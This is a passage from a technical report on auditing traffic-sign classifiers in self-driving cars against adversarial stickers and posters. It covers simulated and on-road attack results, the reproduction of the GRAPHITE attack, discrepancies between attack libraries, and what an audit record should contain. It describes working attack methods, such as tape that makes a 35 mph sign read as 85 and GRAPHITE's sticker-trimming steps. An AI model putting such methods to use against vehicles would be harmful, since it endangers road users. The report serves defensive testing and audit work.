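|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 0% | 41.8% |
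| 5–10 m | 0% | 10.0% |
| 10–15 m | 28.7% | 23.8% |
| 15–20 m | 68.7% | 65.4% |
| 20–45 m (five bands) | 100% | 99.9–100% |
| Average of all nine bands | 66.4% | 71.2% |

Beyond 20 metres, this detector could not find any stop sign, attacked or not, so failures that would have happened anyway were counted as attack successes. Between 10 and 20 metres, it detected the attacked sign slightly more often than the ordinary one. The patch reduced detection only in the last 10 metres, when the tracker had already registered the sign. A results column for the unaltered sign would have shown this without a simulator.

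Attacks on detectors with a longer range failed for a different reason. A car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop. One of these detectors still detected an attacked sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker never lost the sign before the car had to brake.

The researchers then redesigned two of the attacks to work from the farthest point at which the car can detect the sign to the last point at which it can still stop. They also gave more weight to views in which the sign is small and distant, because an approaching car captures more frames at those distances. With these changes, the car ran the stop sign in about 70% of simulated drives on average. Against the newest of the three detectors tested, the redesigned attack succeeded in all ten drives at 35 mph and in eight of ten at 30 mph. At 25 mph, it succeeded in one of ten after a further change.

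The rest of the car affected the result as much as the attack did. At 35 mph, one of the original attacks succeeded in 50% of drives with one tracker setting and gentle braking, but in none when the same car could brake hard. Stopping from that speed takes about 36 metres when braking at 3.4 m/s² and about 20 metres at 6 m/s², so a car that brakes gently has to recognise the sign from farther away, where the attack is strongest.

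One weakness of the simulation is that it treated frames within a distance band as independent, dropping detections at random in each frame at the rate measured for that distance. Real misses come in longer runs, and a tracker loses a sign only after a long run of misses. The finding that no original attack worked may therefore be somewhat too reassuring.

### Tests on production cars

*NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) suggested that movement alone would protect cars. Researchers attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it. The detector rarely misread the altered prints, because distance and angle kept changing. But even unaltered prints were hard to detect, and in one comparison the detector found neither kind from 1.5 metres away. Attackers have since learned to optimise a pattern over many distances and angles, which answers most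 of the paper's argument.

Morgulis and colleagues, who worked for the car-electronics supplier Harman, published what they described as the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial system. They had no access to the car's software, so they designed about 1,500 altered speed limit signs using their own classifiers. They showed these on a television screen to a camera, with a second classifier standing in for the car, and kept about 100 that fooled this classifier from more than 90% of the viewing positions. They then chose a smaller set by hand, printed it, and drove past the signs at 30 to 70 km/h on a test track in Israel.

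About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car. These signs had passed a strict selection, and the rate for all 1,500 designs would presumably have been far lower. The rate also depends on how success is defined. Some signs made the recognition system freeze for about a minute, and the researchers counted this as a success. They counted no reaction as a failure, although a car that ignores a speed limit sign may also drive too fast.

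The best-known demonstration came in February 2020 from the security company McAfee. Its researchers first designed stickers to fool their own webcam classifier, then tried them on two 2016 Teslas with a Mobileye camera. The cars read a 35 mph sign as 85. The team removed the stickers one by one, and the error persisted even when only a strip of black tape about 5 cm long was left, extending the middle bar of the 3. With a particular cruise control function switched on, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the tester braked well before it reached that speed.

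The tape test shows that a misread sign could make a production car accelerate, even without an optimised pattern. It is weaker evidence about later cars. CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape* reported that Tesla had stopped using these cameras in 2016. In McAfee's limited tests, a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's newest camera did not misread the sign.

Neither experiment could show how common the weakness was. Wang, Xie and colleagues set out to measure this in commercial systems, in a study that appeared at the security conference NDSS in 2025. They tried published hiding and appearing attacks on cars from several brands, and 28 of 30 combinations had no effect. The other two worked every time against the function concerned, so the overall success rate of 6.67% does not mean that every car has a 7% risk.

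The researchers found a likely reason, which they call spatial memorization. Once a commercial system has recognised a sign, it tends to keep the sign in memory for that location, even if the camera loses sight of it. The usual average over frames doesn't capture this, so they developed success measures that model how this memory affects the whole system.

A simplified calculation that treats the approach as five independent stretches shows why the effect is so large. A hiding attack has to prevent recognition in all five, because the car remembers the sign after one recognition. If it succeeds in 90% of cases in each stretch, it hides the sign on only 0.9⁵ = 59% of approaches. An appearing attack needs just one recognition, so if the car accepts the false sign in only 30% of cases in each stretch, the attack succeeds on 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% of approaches. The hiding attack's average success rate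 per frame is three times that of the appearing attack, but it succeeds less often when judged by what the dashboard displays. Several of the study's seven observations challenge earlier claims because the new measures change how the attacks compare.

The low success rate is limited evidence of security because the attackers had not designed their patterns for these cars or for their memory. A later attack did much better. Ma and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures that a detector reads as a particular sign but most people do not, for example by replacing the word on a stop sign with a ghost. They printed the pictures as posters 60 cm square and drove two production cars from leading brands past them, ten times in each arrangement. The cars displayed a 5 km/h limit or a "children crossing" warning in 97% of drives.

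The cars' memory probably helped the attack succeed, since a car needed to recognise the false stop sign only once. In the team's own recordings at night, a detector recognised the sign in only 47.8% of frames, but the researchers argue that a car with memory could still accept it every time. They moved each car away from the site between drives to clear its memory, as Wang, Xie and colleagues recommend. An auditor who skips this step may count ten successful attacks even though the car recognised the sign only on the first drive and relied on memory for the rest.

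The result comes from tests of two cars and two kinds of sign on one sunny afternoon. Ningfei Wang and Qi Alfred Chen worked on all three of these system-level studies, so confirmation from an unconnected group would be valuable. Even so, a car maker can no longer cite the 6.67% as a general reason to rate such attacks unlikely to succeed.

### Why not just knock the sign over?

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) questions why someone who wants to cause a crash at a junction would use a subtle pattern. They could cover the stop sign with a bag or a picture of another sign, or knock it over, without knowing anything about machine learning. Knocking it over works in any light and from any angle. Storms also blow signs down, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing ones anyway. The paper also doubts that a classifier is better if it resists tiny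 changes but reads ordinary signs less accurately.

It is hard to explain why an attacker targeting one junction would put an adversarial sticker on the stop sign rather than cover it with a bag. A map that records the stop sign is a sensible defence because it helps against both.

Even according to the paper, a less noticeable change may be easier to deny and may work longer before anyone detects it. A road crew will probably replace a fallen sign within days. McAfee's tape could have stayed up much longer, because many people who saw the sign didn't realise anyone had altered it.

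Drivers and everybody else at the junction may also notice that something is wrong with a covered sign, whereas an altered sign misleads only the car. Ma and colleagues compared human and machine recognition by removing one feature at a time from generated stop signs and showing the results to 100 people and a detector.

| Feature removed | People who saw a stop sign | Detector saw a stop sign |
|---|---|---|
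| Text | 19% | 82% |
| Colour | 28% | 69% |
| Shape | 35% | 62% |
| Pattern | 37% | 71% |

People relied most on the word, while the detector relied most on the shape. In a separate survey of 121 people, 21% thought the attack images contained a real sign, compared with 90% for an ordinary sign. The attack images were still conspicuous, since only 41% thought they would be likely to see something like them in daily life.

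An adversarial pattern could also make a car detect a sign that isn't there, which removing a real sign cannot do. A false 5 km/h limit on a motorway could make a car brake in front of following traffic, and the attacker could put the pattern on a billboard or the back of a lorry without touching any official sign. An ordinary counterfeit sign could have the same effect on the car, but human drivers would see it too and might report it.

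For an approval authority, the most important difference between adversarial patterns and vandalism is scale. A vandal has to tamper with each sign separately, whereas a pattern that works on one car may work on every car with the same camera and software. According to McAfee, over 40 million vehicles had Mobileye's camera system, although only some had the version McAfee tested. Somebody still has to put up each sticker, and the results from commercial cars show that a pattern often fails on another brand. But within one model line, an attacker has to find the pattern only once. A software update can then protect the whole fleet against that pattern, though no update can protect against a missing sign.

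McAfee called its own work "highly academic at this time". Simpler forms of sabotage exist, which justifies giving sign attacks a moderate priority in a risk assessment but not leaving them out, particularly for cars that set their own speed.

### Component tests and system tests in an audit

A classifier-only test works well for comparing two versions of the same classifier. If a supplier retrains its network and accuracy under the same attack falls from 60% to 40%, the auditor can learn in an afternoon, without a car, that the new version is less robust to that attack. The test can also find weaknesses. If the network reads an altered stop sign as a speed limit, for example, engineers have a specific error to investigate.

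A classifier test cannot establish how often a car will do the wrong thing. Alagarswamy and colleagues tested their sign classifier without a detector or tracker, so the 21% accuracy under PGD does not mean that a car would misread four out of five attacked signs. An accuracy of 95% would not have shown that a car was safe either, because an attacker could hide the sign from the detector or exploit an error that lasts the whole time the car is approaching the sign.

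| Statement in the audit report | Test that can support it |
|---|---|
| The new version resists this attack better than the old one | Classifier, with the same images and settings |
| An attacker can turn this stop sign image into a speed limit | Classifier, with one working example |
| The tracker filters out the errors this sticker causes | Recorded approaches, through detector, classifier and tracker |
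| The car stops at the line despite the sticker | Full driving software in simulation, checked on a track |
| This model displays the correct limit | Drives in the production car |

The tracker or the map may catch a classifier's errors, but a supplier who uses this argument to dismiss a poor classifier score should have to support it with a test of the complete system. The same classifier may go into several cars, and a safeguard in one may be missing from the others.

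Simulation is the practical way to cover many speeds, distances and starting positions, but it needs a measure of driving, such as whether the car crossed the stop line. Ma and colleagues found that their false stop sign made a simulated car stop in all ten runs, while three earlier attacks never did. One of the earlier patterns began to work only at about 15 metres, too late to affect the car's decision. *AD$^2$* (2026) evaluates attacks on systems that go from sensor data to driving commands without a separate sign classifier, so a classifier test isn't possible for them. It first records how the car drives undisturbed, then compares how much of the route the car completes and how many traffic offences it commits under attack.

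A track test checks whether the simulation modelled the camera, the print and the brakes correctly. Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe driving robots that follow a programmed path and positioning equipment accurate to about a centimetre, so a laboratory can closely repeat a vehicle's approach to a sign. They also warn that good results under artificial conditions do little for safety unless the tests represent real traffic. For a sticker, that means mounting the sign at the roadside at its normal height and testing in poor light as well.

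Track time limits the number of drives, which leaves the car's true success rate uncertain. If a car reads an attacked sign correctly on all ten drives, the auditor can be 95% confident only that it does so more than about 74% of the time, even if the drives are independent. Because the same sign tends to give the same result on every lap, the auditor learns more from ten drives past ten different altered signs than from a hundred past one.

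## Why repeating a published attack gives different numbers

A second run of a published attack on a classifier can differ from the published result by anything from 0.01 to more than 70 percentage points. This happens even though the test needs only a stored network, stored images and a program, which should make it easier to repeat than a drive past a sign, where the light and camera angle vary.

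Repeating a test can mean three things. In a repeatability check, a laboratory reruns its own test to see whether it gets the same number. In a reproducibility check, another laboratory runs the test with the same weights, images and program. In a replicability check, another laboratory uses a new network, new images or its own version of the attack to see whether the finding still holds. Some fields swap the last two terms.

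The German audit team could rerun its PGD attack and should get very nearly 21.40%. Outsiders cannot reproduce that number without the missing settings. They could train their own ResNet-18 on GTSRB and attack it, and a score of 5% or 40% would still support the finding that such a classifier falls far below 90%. Reproducibility matters most in a dispute, because a supplier contesting a failed result needs to run the same test as the auditor.

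### GRAPHITE, an attack that trims its own sticker

The most detailed attempt to repeat a published attack on traffic signs concerns GRAPHITE. Feng, Mangaokar and colleagues (2020), in *GRAPHITE*, wanted a program that chooses the shape and position of a sticker automatically. The attack looks for a small mask M and a change d that minimise

λ · (number of pixels in M) − (share of views read as the target sign).

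The views are random changes of angle, distance and light, as in EOT. The share of views that the classifier reads as the target sign is called transform-robustness, and λ sets how much a small sticker matters compared with a reliable one. With full access to the classifier, the attack works as follows:

1. Allow changes to the whole sign and run PGD over 100 random views.
2. Estimate how much each small square of the change contributes, and remove the four squares that contribute least.
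3. Run PGD again on the remaining area.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack no longer works in at least 80% of views, then keep the last version that did.

Feng's team took ten types of German traffic sign and tried to make the classifier read each one as each of the other nine, for 90 pairs in total. Transform-robustness averaged 77.53%, and the changes covered an average of 8.82% of the image.

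The average success rate of 77.53% largely results from the stopping rule. In 84 of the 90 pairs, the attack reached the required 80%, and those pairs averaged 80.60% because the program kept trimming the stickers until the success rate was close to that minimum. The other six pairs must have averaged about 35%. A stronger search would mainly produce smaller stickers rather than a higher success rate, so anyone repeating the attack should also compare sticker sizes.

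The same paper contains a very similar figure for a different test. A version of GRAPHITE that uses only the classifier's final label averaged 77.8% over all 1,806 pairs of GTSRB signs, with stickers about twice as large. A reader who finds "GRAPHITE, 78%" in a report can't tell which attack it refers to.

### The Joint Research Centre's attempt

In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Ronan Hamon and Henrik Junklewitz of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked whether a security analyst could use a published attack in a risk assessment. They chose the white-box version of GRAPHITE because it came with code and was better documented than the alternatives. They reimplemented it from the paper and the code, and ran it on the same dataset, classifier design and ten sign types as the GRAPHITE paper.

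The paper did not describe every step precisely. Hamon and Junklewitz found some settings only in the code, including the number of iterations, the step size and parts of the trimming procedure. They also had to fix technical faults in the code before they could use it for comparison.

The maximum number of PGD iterations per round still differs between the two papers. Feng and colleagues give 50 for GRAPHITE and 200 for a simpler attack used as a comparison. Hamon and Junklewitz used 200 and cite the GRAPHITE paper for it. The code may differ from the paper, or the 200 may be the value for the simpler attack. A third laboratory repeating the attack would have to choose between the two published values.

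The researchers first compared the altered images. Those from the new program differed from the originals by an average of 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 3 brightness levels out of 255. The difference roughly doubled when they optimised over 10 random views instead of 100. They then compared success rates.

| Test | Average success |
|---|---|
| Published result | 77.53% |
| New program, same kinds of view | 75.37% |
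| New program, no changes of view | 68.44% |
| New program, different kinds of view | 54.97% |

The two-point gap in the second row could easily be due to chance. In a related test, success rates varied between pairs with a standard deviation of 34 points, so an average over 90 independent pairs would have a margin of error of about 7 points. However, the comparison leaves out sticker sizes. A weaker attack could reach the same rate with a larger sticker, so similar rates do not show that the two attacks are equally strong.

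The drop to 54.97% is more important for an audit, because only the kinds of view changed while the attack and the classifier stayed the same. If a rule allowed a sticker to succeed in at most 60% of views, the classifier would fail with the original views and pass with the new ones. Hamon and Junklewitz suspect that the attack is overfitted to its default views. The 68.44% fits this explanation, since an undistorted picture should be the easiest case. However, their description does not make fully clear whether they removed the changes of view from the search or only from the final test.

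### Simulated disturbances and a printed patch

Hamon and Junklewitz simulated what might go wrong when someone prints a patch, sticks it on a sign and photographs it. They rotated the patch by 5 degrees or changed its hue. They also altered the whole image by blurring it, adding noise, making it too bright or too dark, raising or lowering its saturation, or changing the perspective.

| Disturbance | Average success |
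|---|---|
| None added | 0.70 |
| Darker image | 0.54 |
| Brighter image | 0.35 |
| Changed perspective | 0.23 |
| All types together, darker and less saturated | 0.18 |
| All types together, brighter and more saturated | 0.07 |

Perspective alone removed two-thirds of the attack's success, so most of the fall to 0.07 doesn't depend on an unlucky combination of conditions. It is harder to judge how often a car's camera would meet such conditions, because the study gives their strengths as software settings, such as 0.5 for perspective, rather than as viewing angles or measured light levels. Another laboratory could repeat the simulation but could not easily recreate the conditions around a real sign.

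The physical test used a real European stop sign in a laboratory, with patches printed on ordinary A4 paper and placed as accurately as possible. The attack was fairly robust to changes in lighting, but angle and distance affected it strongly. In one pair of photographs, a small camera adjustment made the difference between success and failure. The researchers intended the test to be qualitative and give no success rate.

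They concluded that they had reproduced the digital results, which took considerable time, but had not found a stable way to produce robust printed patches. They thought this difficulty would currently lower the threat rating of such attacks. The lower rating is reasonable only until somebody publishes a printed patch that works.

The study covers one version of one attack, one small classifier and ten sign types, and its researchers had limited time. Feng's team had more success with real stickers generated by the black-box version of the attack. In one field test, the classifier read the altered sign as the chosen 30 km/h limit in 201 of 210 photographs. The Joint Research Centre's experience with paper patches shows that two specialists with the paper and the code could not readily get a physical attack to work. It does not refute Feng's result, because the Centre did not test the black-box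 version.

### One attack name, several programs

Libraries implement the same attack differently, so shared software only partly solves the problem. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) credits common threat models, datasets and software with making image-attack results easier to reproduce, and Hamon and Junklewitz welcomed standard attack libraries such as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART).

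*AttackBench* compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks from six libraries and the original researchers' code. Each ran with its default settings and could query the network at most 2,000 times per image, with requests for outputs and gradients both counted. The benchmark's optimality score measures how close an attack's changes come to the smallest found by any of the attacks, and the best possible score is 100%.

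The table compares five libraries' implementations of PGD on one CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks. An attack counts as successful however much it changes the image, so a working attack should reach 100% success.

| Library | Success, L-infinity | Success, L2 | Optimality, L-infinity | Optimality, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 100% | 100% | 97.3% | 75.9% |
| Foolbox | 100% | 100% | 96.5% | 87.3% |
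| DeepRobust | 100% | 41.4% | 85.4% | 45.2% |
| ART | 100% | 100% | 85.3% | 86.6% |
| TorchAttacks | 100% | 100% | 85.1% | 77.1% |

No library is the safe choice for both norms. AdvLib finds the smallest changes under L-infinity but does worse than Foolbox and ART under L2. DeepRobust's PGD works under L-infinity, but its L2 version succeeded on only 21.1% of images against an undefended network, while the other four libraries succeeded on all of them. An auditor using DeepRobust would have recorded about 79% accuracy for a network whose true accuracy under that attack was zero.

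Default values explain some of the largest gaps. Under the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, APGD (the self-adjusting version of PGD in AutoAttack) scored 90.9% for optimality in its original code and 26% in ART. By default, ART starts the attack from five random points and the original code starts from one. Extra starts normally make an attack stronger, but here they used up the permitted queries before the program could try smaller budgets. The low score therefore partly reflects the benchmark's query limit, and an auditor with more computing time might see a much smaller gap.

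Implementations also differ in their default loss. On ImageNet photographs under L-infinity, AdvLib's APGD scored 97% and the original code scored 39.1%. AdvLib uses a loss based on the differences between the network's output scores, while the original runs used cross-entropy. The reimplementation did far better here, so always using the original code is not a reliable rule either.

Some attack programs contain errors. TorchAttacks' version of DeepFool could crash when it processed several images together, because it looked up a class one place past the end of the list. Errors that produce a believable number are more dangerous than crashes, because the auditor may not notice them. Results also depend on the library version. After the maintainers correct an error or change a default, the same command runs a different attack.

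*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by members of the same team, warns against relying on ready-made attacks without thorough validation, especially in regulatory work. The usual check with a very large budget would have immediately revealed the problem with DeepRobust's L2 attack.

### How many images at once

Attack programs usually process images in batches to save time, and few people would think of the batch size as an attack setting.

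In *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness*, Redgrave and Crum (2023) ran the same PGD attack on the same 10,000 photographs, varying the batch size from 1 to 128 images. Against InceptionV3, the L2 attack succeeded on 94.54% of the images when it processed them one at a time and on 85.47% when it processed them in batches of 128. The drop was smaller under L-infinity and for two of the other three networks.

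The cause was that common machine-learning software averages the loss over the batch by default. In a batch of 128 images, this makes each image's gradient 128 times smaller. PGD uses only the gradient's direction, so the change in size would not matter in exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers with limited precision, and very small gradients can lose information or round to zero. When Redgrave and Crum summed the losses instead, the attack kept its strength at every batch size. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers weakened it regardless of batch size.

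In a more extreme case from AttackBench, TorchAttacks' APGD, run in batches of 128, queried each network once, computed no gradient and stopped. Under L2, it recorded a 5.2% success rate against the undefended network, presumably from images the network already misread. The resulting 94.8% accuracy would have passed the German audit's 90% threshold, although the attack had done nothing. When the researchers ran the L-infinity version one image at a time, it succeeded on every image and matched the original code. The failure may come from how the library interacts with the benchmark's query counter, in which case an auditor using the library alone might never see it.

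### Random starts and rounding

Most other differences between runs on the same equipment are small. PGD usually starts from a random point, so some images survive one run and not the next. If 100 of the 2,580 images in an audit each have an even chance of surviving, the number of survivors typically varies by about 5, or 0.2 percentage points. AutoAttack varies even less. *Improving Neural Network Robustness via Persistency of Excitation* (2021) reports differences of 0.01% or none between its runs.

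Results can also vary because a graphics processor adds many numbers at the same time, in an order that can change from run to run. Computers round after every addition, so the order can change the last digits of the sum. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. According to *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025), outputs can also depend on how software groups the inputs, even with a fixed random seed.

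These differences rarely change an average score. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports consistent results from three PGD experiments run with and without a software patch that fixes the order of operations. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, made the same comparison on networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations. Under PGD at one budget, an average of 326 out of 500 classifications were correct with either setting.

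The same researchers then searched for the order of additions that would do the most harm, and the average fell to 309, a loss of 3.4 points. They also found that another program running on the same processor could push some inputs into the wrong class at least 75% of the time. They estimated that robustness could be overstated by up to 4.6%. This is an upper range for a deliberate attack on the hardware, measured on networks unusually sensitive to the order of additions, so it is a poor estimate of how much results would vary when an auditor runs the same test twice on a sign classifier.

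Changing the hardware can change the results more than repeating a run does. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the outputs of 87,840 models on several platforms. Outputs deviated from the baseline for 0.2% of the models on AMD hardware, 0.4% on Intel, 5.1% on Huawei's Ascend and 14.1% on a Mac. These are shares of models with any discrepancy, not shares of images whose label changed. *The Integer Alibi* (2026) likewise notes that the same weights and inputs do not guarantee identical results on different systems. An auditor may attack a network on a laboratory computer while the car runs it on a different chip, often with lower-precision numbers.

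Whether rounding changes a label depends on the margin between the two highest scores. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) notes that, for medical images, a numerical difference is harmless while the margin is large and becomes visible when it changes the leading answer. A difference of 0.001 has no effect on the label if a classifier gives "stop" a score of 9.0 and "give way" 4.0, but it can reverse the order if the scores are 6.0002 and 6.0001. Minimum-distance attacks stop close to such ties, so their images are the most likely to fail on another machine. PGD with a fixed budget often pushes images well past the tie, which leaves more room for rounding error.

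None of these small effects could have turned the 21% score in the German audit into a pass. But they matter when a classifier gets 2,324 of 2,580 answers right and needs 2,323 to pass, because it could fail on the next run.

### Retrained and different classifiers

A laboratory that cannot obtain the original weights has to train its own network, and training is also random. Some training choices have modest effects. For example, in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), training with batches of 512 images instead of 128 raised accuracy under attack by 0.88 percentage points.

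A new random seed sometimes matters much more. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) studied TRADES, a common method for training networks to resist attacks. With identical settings and different seeds, some networks had far higher accuracy under ten steps of PGD than under AutoAttack. Square, the part of AutoAttack that needs no gradients, accounted for most of the difference, which indicates masked gradients. A supplier could therefore retrain a network that has no masked gradients, change only the seed, and get one that passes a PGD test but is no harder to fool.

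The same attack's success rate can fall anywhere between 0% and 100%, depending on the classifier's network design and training set. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* applied one attack method to several designs, each trained on both American (LISA) and German (GTSRB) signs. The researchers printed altered stop signs, pinned them to a white wall and moved a camera towards them. The table shows how often each classifier gave the wrong answer the attack was aiming for, with an inconspicuous pattern and with a more visible one.

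| Classifier design | Training signs | Inconspicuous | Visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | American | 100% | 100% |
| LISA-CNN | German | 1.71% | 39.14% |
| GTSRB-CNN | American | 52.01% | 61.0% |
| GTSRB-CNN | German | 2.71% | 4.62% |
| Network that first straightens the image | American | 0% | 0% |
| Network that first straightens the image | German | 0% | 100% |

LISA-CNN looks defenceless in the first row and almost immune to the inconspicuous pattern in the second, although the two rows differ only in the training signs and the patterns computed for them. The rates on German signs are also well below the 87.5% that Eykholt's team measured for GTSRB-CNN in its drive-by test. That team used a different attack and different training signs, so the lower rates are not a failed reproduction. They show that a classifier's name and the word "stickers" are not enough to predict an attack's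 success rate.

The rates of 0% and 100% are also uncertain because each comes from one printed sign and one approach. A second print for the same classifier might have given a very different rate.

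## What a configuration record should contain

A configuration record describes a test in enough detail for another laboratory to repeat it. It has to address the four causes of failed repetitions that Hamon and Junklewitz identify: random elements in the software, unavailable weights, settings missing from the publication, and code that differs from the published description.

Every field needs an entry, even if it is "not applicable" or "unknown". If the line for restarts is empty, the auditor may have used a single start or forgotten to write down ten. The laboratory checklist from IECEx, the international certification scheme for equipment used in explosive atmospheres, avoids this problem by giving each requirement a status (yes, no or not applicable) and a reference to the relevant laboratory document.

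### The model and the images

The first entry is a hash of the weights file, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so a second laboratory can confirm that it has the same file, and the supplier can publish the hash without revealing the weights. The hash also changes if the supplier converts the weights to 8-bit numbers for the car's chip. In that case, the record needs both hashes and a note of which version the auditor attacked.

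Preprocessing covers every operation between the stored image and the network, in order: the crop margin, the rescaling method, the order of the colour channels and the normalisation values. Some software loads colours as red, green, blue and some in the reverse order. If the two orders are confused, the red border of a speed limit sign becomes blue, and the classifier may make errors even without an attack.

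The auditor also has to record the processing stage at which the attack changes the image. A crop of 40 by 40 pixels has 4,800 colour values, but after rescaling to 224 by 224 it has 150,528. An attack on the rescaled crop can change 31 times as many values, most of which the camera never recorded.

The entry for defences should list any filter that refuses to classify suspicious images and state how the auditor counts refusals. Suppose a classifier gets 50 of 100 attacked images right, 20 wrong and refuses to classify 30. Its accuracy is 50% if refusals count as errors, 71% if the auditor leaves them out, and 80% if they count as correct.

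The record should contain the dataset version and a list of the file names used. The German audit probably used 60 images of each sign type. The rarest types in GTSRB's official test set have exactly 60 images each, so the team may well have drawn a balanced sample from that set. But the set contains 750 images of the 50 km/h sign, and without the file names a second laboratory would not know which 60 to use.

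The list should also show which images come from the same physical sign, because attacks on them tend to succeed or fail together. The file names of GTSRB's training images contain this information, but its test images are shuffled, so an auditor has to reconstruct the groups or take new photographs.

Finally, the auditor runs the same software on exactly these images without an attack and records the accuracy. A low figure points to a loading or preprocessing error, which would otherwise look like damage from the attack.

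### The threat model and the attack

The threat model explains why the auditor chose a particular attack. Fernández Llorca and colleagues find no scientific consensus on which norms suit attacks on autonomous cars, so an auditor cannot cite a standard perturbation budget. They recommend that audits include both targeted and untargeted attacks, so the record needs a separate entry for each.

They also rank attack evidence on four levels. At level I, somebody has shown a weakness in a type of AI used in cars, but on an unrelated task such as face detection. Level II covers a relevant task such as sign classification, level III a test vehicle or similar testbed, and level IV a car on the road. Recording the level would help keep readers from mistaking a GTSRB score, which is level II, for a result about cars.

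The attack itself needs the most fields.

| Field | Why another laboratory needs it |
|---|---|
| Software, version and all default values | Libraries run different attacks under the same name |
| Loss | One loss can find errors that another misses |
| Norm, budget and pixel scale | 0.3 can mean 76 brightness levels or less than one |
| Step size and number of steps | Together they limit how far the search can go |
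| Start | The original image or a random point, and how the software picks it |
| Restarts | Combining runs and averaging them give different scores |
| Target rule | Any wrong label, a random one or a named one |
| Query limit | Some programs count gradients as queries and others do not |
| Stopping rule | A search that stops early may miss errors |
| Image returned | The last one, the first success or the one with the highest loss |

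The auditor should record a library's commit identifier as well as its version number, because two development copies can have the same version number but different code. The commit identifier specifies the exact state of the source code.

The record should also state which image the attack software returns, a setting that is easy to overlook. PGD may fool the classifier at step 12 but produce an image at step 40 that the classifier labels correctly. Software that returns only the last image then records a failure, even though it found a working attack.

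The record should state the attack's stopping rule in steps or queries, not minutes. *AdvSecureNet* (2024) reports that running FGSM on CIFAR-10 images with a single graphics processor took 0.19 minutes in the AdverTorch library and 0.82 minutes in ART. If PGD showed the same difference, a laboratory using AdverTorch could run about four times as many steps in the same time as one using ART.

### Randomness, hardware and results

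A random seed is a number that makes a program's random choices repeatable. If the whole run uses one seed, the starting point for each image depends on how many images the program has already processed, so changing the image order or the batch size changes the starting points. Deriving a separate seed from each file name avoids this.

The auditor also records the processor, its driver, the numerical precision and the batch size. The simplest way to preserve the software is to save it as a container, which packages the program with the libraries it depends on. This becomes more useful as libraries age. When Fernández Llorca and colleagues surveyed attack libraries in December 2023, AdvBox had shown no activity since August 2022.

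The results need one line per image, as in this invented example. The margin is the gap between the classifier's two highest scores under attack.

| Image | True sign | Without attack | Under attack | Margin | Largest change, in levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00017 | Stop | Stop | Stop | 2.1 | 8 |
| 00018 | 30 km/h | 30 km/h | 80 km/h | 0.0004 | 8 |
| 00019 | Give way | Priority road | Priority road | 3.5 | 0 |

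The classifier withstood the attack on the first image. Its error on the second is dangerous, but the margin is so small that running the test on another processor might change the result. It had already misclassified the third image before the attack. A reader can use such a list to calculate the accuracy or success rate under any counting rule.

The auditor should save the altered images both as the exact numbers the attack produced and as image files in a lossless format such as PNG, because JPEG compression would change the pixel values. The exact numbers for 2,580 images of 224 by 224 pixels take up only about 1.6 gigabytes.

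The last group of fields covers the rationale and any deviations, such as images that crashed the software or settings that changed during testing. The auditor writes down the reasons for the budget and threshold before the first run. The auditor then logs every run, including those that do not count towards the verdict, because someone who tries five budgets and reports only one can often choose the verdict.

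### Additional fields for physical tests

A physical test has to describe objects and places as well as software.

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Artwork | File, hash and colour profile |
| Print | Size in millimetres, printer, ink, material and finish |
| Placement | Position on the sign and permitted error |
| Sign | Type, size, height, condition and reflective material |
| Camera | Model, lens, exposure, infrared filter, image processing and software version |
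| Approach | Distances, angles, speed and lane |
| Light and weather | Brightness at the sign, direction of the sun, headlights, rain or fog |
| Frames | Frame rate, frames counted and treatment of missed signs |
| Controls | Results for the clean sign and for a plain sticker of the same shape |

The print and sign materials matter because a glossy sticker can reflect the sun into the camera, and a reflective sign looks much brighter under headlights than a paper patch on it. Testing with a plain sticker shows how many errors come from covering part of the sign, regardless of the pattern.

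The placement tolerance depends on how large the sign appears to the camera. If a sign 60 cm across fills 32 pixels, a 5 mm error shifts the sticker by about a quarter of a pixel, and a 20 mm error by about one pixel. The auditor can first move the sticker in software to find how large an error the attack withstands.

The light field should contain a light-meter reading in lux, taken at the sign, which another laboratory can try to match. A word like "daylight" is too vague, since outdoor brightness ranges from about 1,000 lux under dark clouds to 100,000 lux in direct sun.

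The attack success rate depends on how frames are counted. If a car drives at 50 km/h from 40 metres to 5 metres before a sign, a camera recording 30 frames a second captures about 76 frames in 2.5 seconds. If the detector misses the sign in 20 of them and the classifier misreads it in 28 of the other 56, the success rate is 50% of classified frames or 37% of all frames. It rises to 63% of all frames if missed signs also count as successes.

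In a production car, the auditor often cannot see individual frames. The record then needs a video of the dashboard and a note of how the auditor cleared the car's memory of the sign between drives.

### The 2023 German test as a record

The next table fills in the record for the PGD test from the paper by Alagarswamy and colleagues and the slides by von Twickel.

| Field | Reported | Not reported |
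|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-18, trained on GTSRB without augmentation | Weights or their hash |
| Preprocessing | Nothing | Input size, rescaling, normalisation |
| Defences | None described | Explicit statement that there were none |
| Images | 2,580 images | File names and method of selection |
| Accuracy without attack | Above 99% | Figure for the same 2,580 images |
| Threat model | Digital attack | Attacker's goal and knowledge |
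| Attack software | PGD, citing the original paper | Library, version, default values |
| Loss | Nothing | Loss |
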